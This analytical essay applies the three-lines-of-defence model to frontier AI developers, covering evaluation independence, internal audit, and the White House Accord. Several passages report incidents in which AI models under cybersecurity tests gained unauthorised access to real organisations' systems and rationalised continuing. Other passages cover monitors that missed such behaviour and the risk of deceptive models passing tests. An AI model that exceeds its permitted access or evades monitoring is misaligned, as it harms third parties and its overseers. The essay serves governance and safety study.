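In its technical reports on the early Gemini models, from 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind called two of these uses development evaluations and assurance evaluations. The teams building a model use development evaluations to improve it during and after training. A group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations, usually at milestones or at the end of a training run, and the results are used in governance and review. The group tests for dangerous capabilities, among other things. It withholds its questions from the developers and gives them only general findings, so that nobody can train the model on the answers.

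Google has since replaced those models and may have changed the arrangement, but the split between development and assurance evaluations is a good one to copy. Development evaluations are first line. Assurance evaluations are second line despite their name, because the group that runs them is outside the model team but still part of management. A director who reads that a model has passed its "assurance evaluations" could easily think an auditor had been involved.

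Google DeepMind reports on severe risks separately. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four domains: information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in September 2025 that, to assess such risks, it builds on "early-warning evaluations" with a wider analysis of what the model can do and explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable. Running the early-warning evaluations can be second-line work, but determining that a risk is acceptable means accepting it, so a group that did both would be a risk owner supplying its own evidence.

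Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels and an approach to mitigation for each type of risk. In April 2026 the company introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains, alongside the critical levels it already used. Someone must be responsible for deciding whether a model has reached each new level.

### Independence against access

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. Testers write better instructions, give the model tools, allow it more time or attempts, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. *From Principles to Rules* calls elicitation crucial because it can significantly improve the capabilities that testers observe.

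Developers are usually best at elicitation because they know which settings the model responds to and which tools it used in training. They also have versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. A tester with only the public version may mistake a refusal for an inability to answer.

But a tester who works for the head of product has a reason to stop early. If the score is under the threshold on Thursday and the launch is on Monday, the tester can easily decide that another week on better instructions wouldn't be worthwhile.

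Poor access and poor independence therefore both lead evaluators to report that a model is less capable than it is. Evaluations can also overstate a model's capabilities, for example when it looks up the answers online instead of solving the problems. This is less dangerous, because it leads the developer to waste money on safeguards it didn't need.

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) notes that in American defence projects, the developer is often a contractor or government laboratory, while the evaluator is often a government team or outside body that tests the model on the kinds of data it may meet in use. This separation suits a buyer who wants to know whether a product will work. A frontier developer testing for dangerous abilities wants to know the most a model could do in skilled hands, and an evaluator can hardly find that out without the developer's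 help. The paper's recommendation that evaluators tell a model's operators what they assumed during testing still applies directly. For a threshold test, that means listing the tools, time and attempts the model had, because a score is hard to interpret without them.

Outsiders with little access can still check a company's reasoning. In *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case*, reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). They assessed the argument's scope and logic, built their own representation of the system and worked through ways it could go wrong. The company clarified the intent of its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. This kind of review can expose a bad inference, but it can't show that a model would have scored 15 points higher with better tools.

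*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work continuously inside a developer, and lists three conditions for meaningful scrutiny: sufficient access, independent evaluators, and accountability for responding to what they find. A company can apply the same conditions to its own staff. The threshold testers would work in the risk office, with the same tools and versions of the model as the training group. The training group would lend them someone who knows the model well, but this person wouldn't decide when to stop testing. Before starting, the testers would write down how much time and how many attempts they will use. The training group would also have to disclose the best score any of its members had obtained, even informally, because the testers may not have seen the model perform that well.

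Thorough testing is expensive, so few companies will want to do it for every model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluations vary widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. A common way to save money is to start with a cheap test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a recommendation to begin with public sets of standard questions and bring in experts for in-depth red teaming only if the score suggests a high potential for misuse.

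Running an expensive test only after a high score on a cheap one saves money, but if poor elicitation keeps the cheap score down, the expensive test never takes place. Whoever decides when to run the expensive test has a large influence on the result. In the version of OpenAI's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, has discretion over when to request "deep dive" evaluations of models that may be at or near critical capability thresholds. Requesting a harder test is second-line work. The discretion is sensible for unusual cases, but it also lets the group skip the harder test when colleagues may be hoping it will. A company could keep the discretion and add a fixed trigger, such as a thorough test for any model that scores within 15 points of the threshold.

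### An invented example: a threshold of 50%

The company and the numbers in this example are invented. The company tests its models on 400 laboratory problems like the ones described earlier. Under its safety framework, a model that solves 50% or more of them has reached a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards before release. Any model that scores at least 35% on the first test must take a second, more thorough one. If the margin of error around the final score includes 50%, the company treats the model as having reached the threshold.

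| What happens to the number | Who does it | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold and the rule for close results | Risk office drafts them and the board adopts them | Second |
| Produce the score of 42% | Development evaluators, who work for the head of research | First |
| Dispute it with a score of 57% | Testers in the risk office | Second |
| Decide whether the model has reached the threshold | Head of research, or the chief executive if they disagree | First |
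| Check how the company arrived at the decision | Internal audit | Third |

The development evaluators give the model one attempt at each of 400 problems with its ordinary tools. It solves 168, or 42%. The margin of error is about five points either way, so the result looks comfortably below 50%. But this margin covers only luck, such as which problems were in the set, not the possibility that the evaluators could have got a higher score from the model. With 100 problems, the margin would have been about ten points, and a model at the 50% threshold could have scored 42% by luck alone.

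Since 42% is above 35%, the risk office runs the thorough test. Giving the model longer to work on each problem adds 24 correct answers, raising the score to 48%. Better tools and instructions, most of them borrowed from the training group's notes, add 20 more, raising it to 53%. Allowing five attempts and counting a problem as solved if any of them succeeds adds another 16, for a total of 228 correct answers, or 57%. If the testers had stopped after the first improvement, they could have honestly reported 48%.

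The development evaluators reply in writing that they accept the extra time and better tools but object to the five attempts, because a novice wouldn't know which of five answers was right. The risk office answers that a patient novice could try all five. This is a good-faith disagreement about what the threshold is supposed to measure. Without the extra attempts the score is 53%, with a margin from about 48% to 58%. That range includes 50%, so the rule for close results applies, and the model counts as having reached the threshold whichever side is right.

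The head of research, who owns the model until a product manager takes it over, signs the decision, and the launch moves back six weeks. He could have asked the chief executive for a waiver, as in the filter example, but he couldn't have ordered a new test with easier conditions and used that score instead. The risk office has no say over what the company does with the six weeks.

Internal audit examines the case five months later. The auditors check that the board adopted the rule for close results before anyone saw a score, that the objection and the reply both reached the head of research, and that the graders marked a sample of 40 answers correctly. They don't try to settle whether the true figure was 53% or 57%. They report to the board that the 42% came from a version of the model three weeks older than the one on sale, and that nobody had recorded why the testers chose five attempts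 rather than three or ten. If the auditors doubted the technical quality of the tests, they could hire a red team, which would report to the head of audit rather than the risk office.

A company with only four evaluators can't staff both sides of this dispute. It could put all four in the risk office and let the training group run its own quick tests, which researchers usually do anyway. Having all four work for the head of research instead would have left the company with 42%.

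### When the test itself is dangerous

The laboratory problems only require the model to answer questions, but testing whether a model can break into a computer means letting it try, often without the safeguards that would normally stop it. An evaluations team that does this creates a risk and runs the precautions against it, so it is a risk owner. This holds even if the team works in the risk office and its report on the model is second-line work. Someone else then has to question whether the precautions are good enough.

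In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached the systems of real organisations, so at both companies the test itself caused the harm.

OpenAI's case is the Hugging Face intrusion described earlier. The company ran the tests itself, on its own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's August technical report, much of the activity came from an internal research model that the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21, a day after connecting it to its own tests.

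OpenAI as a company was plainly accountable for containment, but it is much less clear who inside it was accountable. In addition to the signs engineers noticed in May, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders linked the alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security staff fixed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed on July 7. The leaders handling that response didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen earlier.

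Advising that a test may continue is second-line work if someone else makes the decision. The published account doesn't identify an owner who received the advice in June and accepted the risk of continuing. If there was no such owner, the on-call staff's advice became the decision, even though they hadn't chosen the test and didn't stand to gain from its result.

OpenAI's remedies are consistent with this reading. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the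 activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these changes because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the test. But the plan of action in OpenAI's technical report still assigns responses to teams, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving each dangerous test a named owner who is answerable for containment before anything goes wrong.

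That owner would have had to decide whether to remove safeguards and which tasks to include. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, it found that models using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Removing the safeguards may have been necessary for an accurate score, but it is a large risk to accept without someone signing off on it. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Including a task that may be impossible gives a persistent model a reason to look for other ways to succeed.

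Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had set the tests, but they ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed.

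Schuett warned of gaps that open when two teams each assume the other is watching a risk, and this looks like the same problem between two companies. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right attitude for a risk owner, because a developer can pay someone else to build a test environment, but the model and the decision to run it without safeguards are still the developer's. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, so it had accepted a risk of its own, which shows that public bodies that test dangerous models need risk owners too.

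Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the three incidents by the following day. The earliest dated from April. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out that this incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic said in its defence that it had searched without being asked, and that the two organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything either. Both points are fair, but it is hard to excuse waiting three months to run a search that took a day.

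Anthropic's search had also missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several changes. The company paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them with a live monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to checking before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, stating in the instructions what the model may and may not touch, confirming that the task has a solution, and monitoring the run as it happens. Anthropic says it follows the same practices.

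These are sensible second-line standards for first-line work, but they will help only if somebody checks that testers follow them and if people take the alerts seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers in its training operations had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. Monitors can also fail. A new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying of the incidents because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The live monitors caught these behaviours reliably.

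Anthropic was already working hard on security before this came to light. From April, it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. One likely reason is that the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so a failure there posed little danger to the company. The danger was to other organisations, a kind of risk that the OCC's list of bank risks also omits. An evaluations team that considers only the risks to its employer will miss the risks to organisations its tests can reach over the network.

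Before each dangerous test, the company should have one named person, usually the head of the evaluations team, accept the risk in writing. The statement would list which safeguards are off, who confirmed that the environment is sealed, and who can stop the run at any hour. The security team could build the environment, but it shouldn't be the only one to check it. If the evaluators work in the risk office, a security specialist from outside that office should challenge their precautions, because otherwise the risk office would be reviewing its own work.

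### Checking the testers afterwards

Anthropic's first account of its incidents shows how hard it is for a company to judge its own tests. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, since the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

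Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But the company had trained the models, set the tests and investigated the failure, and its early explanation was the one that reflected best on its models. An auditor could want a second opinion for these reasons without suspecting anyone of bad faith.

The value of a second opinion depends on who decides what it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to look only at events between July 7 and 13. They wrote 91 pages on that week, but the warning signs in May and the advice in June not to stop the run fell outside their scope. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents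 as well as conversations with employees, who may share confidential information.

In both cases, management agreed to the terms of the review. An internal auditor at OpenAI could have commissioned the same work to start in May, because the auditor wouldn't have needed permission from the people whose decisions were under review.

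## Filling the second line's leadership and the third line

After a frontier developer assigns its existing teams to the three lines, the second line usually has members, such as the testers in a risk office and the policy staff who write usage rules, but no head. The third line is usually empty because all the existing teams answer to management.

### What a chief risk officer would do

A chief risk officer usually heads the second line. In Schuett's 2022 proposal, this executive is the single point of accountability for the risk management process and reports both to the chief executive and to the risk committee of the board. That accountability covers only the process. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the model's owner has to explain why the company launched it, while the chief risk officer has to explain why nobody noticed the danger or why the warning never reached the owner.

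One reason to have a single head is that small findings can add up. Suppose evaluators report that a new model is somewhat better at laboratory problems than the last one, the risk office's testers get past its filter a little more often, and a compliance officer notices that trust and safety staff review only the accounts the filter flags. Each of them can reasonably call their own finding minor. Only someone who reads all three reports would notice that a more capable model has a weaker filter and that nobody would see the users who get past it.

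The head of the second line should also be responsible for every kind of risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) found no sign that these companies had a team responsible for risk as a whole. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, handled only catastrophic risks. Anthropic, by contrast, says on its *voluntary commitments* page that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, and that it also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity. A chief risk officer could tell the board, for example, that forty people work on weapons and two on child safety, and ask whether the directors want it that way.

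Schuett expects the second line to judge its success by indicators such as the number of risks it has identified, the number of incidents and the share of staff it has trained. Incident counts are a poor indicator on their own, because they also fall when people stop reporting. It would be more useful for the second line to count how often its objections changed a decision, and to read the cases where they didn't.

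### Extending existing teams or creating new ones

Schuett advises big technology companies, which already have risk management and internal audit teams, to extend both to AI. He thinks a separate AI risk team could diffuse responsibility. For internal audit, he suggests a sub-team or one or more existing auditors who concentrate on AI. Research laboratories usually had neither team in 2022, so he advises them to create the missing roles, which for the third line could mean giving the duties to a single person.

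His two categories no longer fit the companies well. Anthropic expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it goes public, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's October filing. It is as valuable as a big technology company but hasn't had decades to build the same departments. One employee with audit duties might have been enough for a laboratory in 2022, but couldn't cover a company of that size. Google DeepMind looks like a research laboratory but belongs to Alphabet, which has an internal audit function, so the advice to extend existing teams applies to it.

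Extending an existing team to cover AI can fail without anyone noticing. An audit department with hundreds of systems to examine may add "AI models" to its list but spend its time on payment systems, which it knows how to audit. The board approves the audit plan, so it can prevent this by requiring a certain number of days for model risk.

### The officers and committees that companies have instead

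When Schuett updated his article in 2024, he thought frontier developers mostly didn't follow established practice in risk governance. They didn't seem to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. They had safety posts and committees of their own design, which can also be assigned to a line using the four questions.

In the process Hubinger described in 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the final decisions on the capabilities and safeguards reports. If both have to agree, the chief executive accepts the risk and the officer has a veto, which is compatible with a second-line role. If the officer can approve a launch on the chief executive's behalf, the officer accepts the risk and is first line. An officer who also ran research or product development would be first line in either case, because the veto would apply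 to work the officer was responsible for.

Even a properly separated Responsible Scaling Officer would have a narrower job than a chief risk officer, because the role is to carry out one policy. A risk that the policy omits could have no one in charge of it.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, the company's determinations may be reviewed with its Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Reviewing someone else's determination is second-line work, but "may" does not make the review mandatory. If the person making a determination also chooses whether to consult the group, the group can challenge only the decisions brought to it. A fixed trigger for review, like the one suggested earlier for thorough tests, would correct this.

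Within the group, a safety leader whose staff built the filter should not review the claim that the filter works. The process also needs one person to answer for it, so the group can't fill that role.

It has also become less clear who supplies the group with evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The two sides may disagree mainly about what counts as the same team. An American bank would be less likely to have this dispute in public, because its board must approve removing the chief risk executive and would know who ran the unit.

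In 2024, Schuett described Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles. Checking other people's projects against principles is second-line work, as long as the project leads have to answer the council's objections. The council would take on a first-line role if it also decided whether a severe risk was acceptable, a decision Google DeepMind says it makes explicitly for each such risk.

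### Why a committee of first-line leaders is not a second line

Suppose a company has a launch committee of the heads of research, product, security, safety research and legal. The head of product presents a model that has failed one of its tests. The head of security has doubts, but she needs the head of product to delay a feature next month while her staff rebuild the access system. The head of research wants the model released so that his team can have the computing power. The committee approves the launch four to one.

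Nobody behaved badly, and the five leaders probably know more about the model than anyone else in the company. But they all own risks and depend on one another for favours, and none of them has the job of objecting. The vote also makes it hard to hold any one person responsible. If the launch goes wrong, each of the four can say that the committee approved it. Schuett warns about this dilution of responsibility when executives share a role.

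A committee like this is a good place for first-line leaders to exchange information and settle who will do what. The company can keep it but have the head of product sign the decision in his own name. The chief risk officer would attend without a vote and could take a disagreement to the board. Replacing the five leaders with safety staff would help only if those staff don't also build the safeguards they discuss.

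### The case for internal audit

Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, from the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit and tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer. A company needs both because, without an auditor, the board would have to rely on the chief risk officer to judge the accuracy of their own reports.

He expects internal audit to help a frontier developer because auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

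His main example of a practice that may not work is model evaluation. Developers may not test for some dangerous ability, so auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and ask what other developers run. Laboratory results may not show how a model behaves in use, so auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones. The people who build a model often test it during training and may play down bad results, so auditors could oversee meetings about the results and challenge biased interpretations. Most tests record only what a model does, not why, so a deceptive model might pass. Auditors with enough technical skill could look for deception themselves.

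Not all of these suggestions suit an auditor. Checking how the company chooses its tests is ordinary audit work. Predicting results and looking for deception are research problems that many specialists can't solve. Challenging interpretations in meetings is second-line work, and an auditor who argues about a result can't later give the board an independent opinion on whether the meeting handled it well. She could still attend and take notes without speaking.

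His proposal to check compliance with the company's own safety framework is stronger. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2024 contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people deciding would have had a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate, and might have followed the framework only superficially. Auditors could discover this by interviewing staff and reading documents, which they already know how to do. Anthropic has since weakened its pause commitment, but any rule that is expensive to follow creates the same incentive.

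Schuett illustrates the board's need for information with OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then had to resign themselves. They reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett admits that many details aren't public and that nobody can tell what internal audit would have changed. The case still shows how much can depend on whether directors believe what executives tell them.

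The whistleblowing role is the least conventional of the three. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An internal auditor doesn't report to the research lead, and the engineer can show her confidential material because she works at the company. She can then take the matter to the board. This works only if the engineer believes the auditor is independent.

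### Friction, capture and ability

Schuett concedes that executives and senior researchers may find internal auditors distracting and bureaucratic, especially if the auditors might find flaws in their work. Audits can also delay launches. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months more.

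He replies that a delay can benefit the developer too. His example is Alphabet, whose shares fell 9%, losing $100 billion in value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because internal auditors don't usually check what a chatbot says in a demonstration. A better reply is that most audits needn't delay anything. Auditors can examine last quarter's launch while the company prepares the next one, and interrupt only if they find something serious. But auditing after launch invites the opposite complaint, which Schuett reports from other industries, that internal audit comes too late.

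Management can also capture the auditors, because senior managers find informal ways to influence them even when the reporting lines are correct. Schuett calls staying independent an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function. Pay may make capture easier at a company about to go public. If half of the head of audit's wealth is in company shares, she loses money when her report delays a launch, so the board could pay her mostly in cash. Schuett's own remedy is to have outsiders, such as external auditors and independent red teams, work alongside internal audit.

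The benefits also depend on who fills the roles. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett recommends hiring some experienced auditors and training them in AI, and training some AI governance experts in auditing. They will have no established method to follow, since none existed for auditing frontier AI when he wrote and any new one could soon be out of date.

He thinks these limits don't outweigh the benefits, and he is probably right about a company that has no internal audit at all. The simplest useful audits take little technical skill. An auditor who can't judge a test of biological knowledge can still find out that the risk office objected to three launches last year and never got an answer. A company that can fill only one of the two vacancies this year therefore has a good case for hiring the head of audit first. The head of audit can tell the board that the second line has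 no leader, whereas a chief risk officer without an auditor would be reporting on their own work.

### Red teams and ethics boards as substitutes

Companies without an internal audit function sometimes point to their red teams instead. The terminology makes the two easier to confuse, since people use "internal audit" for any audit a company carries out on itself, and alignment researchers talk about auditing a model.

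Unlike a red team, internal audit checks how the company handled the red team's findings and how the red team's work was set up. Suppose a red team finds 12 ways around a filter in March and engineers close nine of them. In June, an internal auditor asks who accepted the risk from the other three, whether that person did so in writing, and whether anyone told the board. She also asks who chose the red team's targets and whether management ruled any out. The red team can't answer the questions about its targets independently, because they concern its own work.

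Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is harder to place because it attacks arguments as well as models. Schuett suggests that technically skilled auditors might do something similar. But the team's reviews inform executives' decisions, while an auditor would tell the board whether those decisions were sound. An internal red team could become part of the third line if it worked for the head of audit and stopped advising the people whose safeguards it attacks.

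Ethics boards are the other candidate. In 2022, Schuett wrote that a board such as Microsoft's Aether Committee or Facebook's Oversight Board could take on third-line duties, typically in addition to internal audit. The board would have to be independent of management but still part of the organisation. If it consists of academics and people from civil society, some of its members could form a working group to do this. In his later article, he lists ethics boards among the outside assurance providers that complement internal audit. The later description fits better, because academics who meet a few times a year can ask good questions about what a company should be doing but can't read 200 launch records to check. They would be more useful advising the board of directors on what the auditors should examine.

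### The White House Accord and its checking team

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest American developers have come to a shared version of the three lines. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. According to a National Law Review commentary, it has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification.

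The signatories commit to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces.

| Layer | What the company promises | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | First line |
| Internal checking team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Second line or third line |
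| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | External assurance |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee and receive reports from the other layers, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | The board |

The checking team is the hardest to place, though there is a textual argument for calling it internal audit. The board committee is to receive reports from the teams operating the controls and from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". No other layer creates an internal auditor, so the drafters may well have meant the checking team.

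But the team must also ensure that "any issues are remediated". An internal auditor can check whether management has repaired a fault and tell the board if it hasn't. A checking team with the authority to order the repair is making a management decision and will later have to judge the result. The Accord also doesn't require the team to be independent of management, so a team that reports to the chief technology officer would satisfy the wording.

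It is safer to treat the checking team as second line by default. It would be third line if the board committee appointed its head and approved its plan, and the owners of the controls remained responsible for repairs. The distinction matters because a company could use its risk office as the checking team, hire an outside evaluator, and truthfully report that it has all four layers while having no internal audit.

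The Accord also leaves out part of the second line's usual work. The checking team and the outside auditor both ask whether controls work as intended, but neither has to ask whether the intended standard is high enough. If the company in the earlier filter example lowered its standard from 95 blocked attacks in every 100 to 85, the filter that stopped 88 would meet it, and both the team and the auditor could report success. A second line would challenge the new standard, and internal audit would ask whether the control was adequate as well as whether it worked. Under the Accord, only the board committee might question the standard, and its members would have to notice the change themselves.

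The outside layer is loosely defined too. The signatories set no qualifications for the auditor, no standard of independence and no duty to publish the results, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Companies can also choose between an "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator usually measures models, while an auditor examines how a company runs itself. A company that hires only evaluators may learn a lot about its models but nothing about whether warnings reach the person who decides.

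### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed since

Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that its board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its current members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither runs a part of Anthropic, so the committee looks much like the Accord's fourth layer, and it supplies one thing Schuett found missing in 2024. But two directors with other careers will depend heavily on whoever prepares their papers, and a committee without an internal auditor gets most of its papers from management.

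Going public won't necessarily fill the third line. Anthropic will come under Nasdaq's governance requirements, which didn't explicitly mention the three lines model when Schuett checked them in 2022. Internal audit has also traditionally concentrated on finance, so an investor who learns that a developer has internal auditors should ask whether they examine its models or only its accounts.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors apply a harder test by asking whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That is a sensible question about any second-line veto. A company can't prove the answer in advance, but it can have internal audit report to the board each time someone uses the veto or tries to.

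OpenAI has taken the most visible step towards the Accord's outside layer. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, it named four organisations whose staff will work with its internal models and systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

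Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would catch them. METR will run an alignment assessment and a monitoring assessment, both focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Of the four, this comes closest to auditing because it examines the company's tests rather than its models. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so much of its work is outside support for the first line, although it will also publish findings.

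As ITPro describes their tasks, none of the four will examine how OpenAI makes decisions. In June, a cybersecurity test was allowed to continue, and nobody seems to have been responsible for that decision. An assessor who studies models and monitors could miss another decision like it.

Critics also doubt that the assessors will see enough. Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI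 replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Some limits are reasonable for outsiders who may also work with competitors. But the rule about contacts would discourage the frightened engineer in Schuett's example, who needs to talk to someone without the company knowing. An internal auditor could hear the engineer out, read the messages, and tell the board what the assessors could not see.

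The board also needs to be independent, which the Accord doesn't define either. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which is published by critics, only two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the board of the company the Foundation controls. Directors who sit on both boards aren't necessarily managers, so they can still question management. But they have to weigh the Foundation's mission against the interests of the company's investors, and they may be more willing to tolerate the same warning when a share sale is close.

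In comments to NPR, Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, defended the depth of the assessors' access. Despite the title, someone who speaks for the company about its own programme isn't giving the board assurance in the IIA's sense. Her job may still be useful, since four outside organisations with different scopes need someone inside OpenAI to arrange access.

Someone other than the assessors has to combine their findings for the board. The IIA's standards give this task to the chief audit executive, who must coordinate with internal and external assurance providers to avoid duplicated work and gaps. Schuett wrote in 2024 that frontier developers had little assurance to coordinate. OpenAI now has four outside assessors, a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. If it has no chief audit executive, the directors on that committee will have to identify the unexamined risks themselves.

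## Checking the map against reporting lines at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A map of activities shows who does what, but whether an objection makes any difference also depends on whom people report to. A company that has finished its map should compare it with its organisation chart and look for four faults: an owner who can't stop the work, a reviewer who reports to the person reviewed, an activity nobody is responsible for, and a team in two lines of defense.

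### Four faults and how to spot them

An owner who can't stop the work owns the risk in name only. This usually shows in the records of the last incident, where the owner had to ask somebody else for permission to pause, or staff spent the first hours finding out who could give it. Control over restarting matters as much. If a research lead halts a test on Friday and the head of infrastructure can restart it on Monday without asking, the research lead has little authority. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff hadn't always known. A company can easily test this by asking an owner to halt a harmless run on a Sunday night and timing how long it takes.

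An auditor can use an organization chart to check whether a reviewer reports to the person reviewed, by tracing both people's managers upward until the chains meet. If they meet at the person under review, the review is first-line quality control. If they meet one level higher, at an executive who wants the launch, the reviewer has some protection, but that executive still influences both salaries. If the chart is out of date, the auditor can instead compare the first and final versions of ten test reports to see whether the worrying sentences became milder.

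An activity that nobody is responsible for is harder to spot, because an organisation chart shows only work that somebody does. One sign is that two teams each name the other when an auditor asks who is responsible. Another is a risk in the company's safety framework that is assigned to no named person, or to someone who has left. Reorganisations often cause these gaps, so a good time to check is a month after one, by comparing the old list of duties with the new chart. A former OpenAI employee described the problem in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete. Even from inside the company, this person could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it.

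It is common and often harmless for one team to sit in two lines, but it becomes a problem when the same people do a piece of work and review it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions for the board, had this problem when the company created it in May 2024. According to Obsolete, its original members included chief executive Sam Altman, the heads of safety and security, and the chief scientist, so managers were helping to oversee their own decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair it.

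### OpenAI's map before the merger

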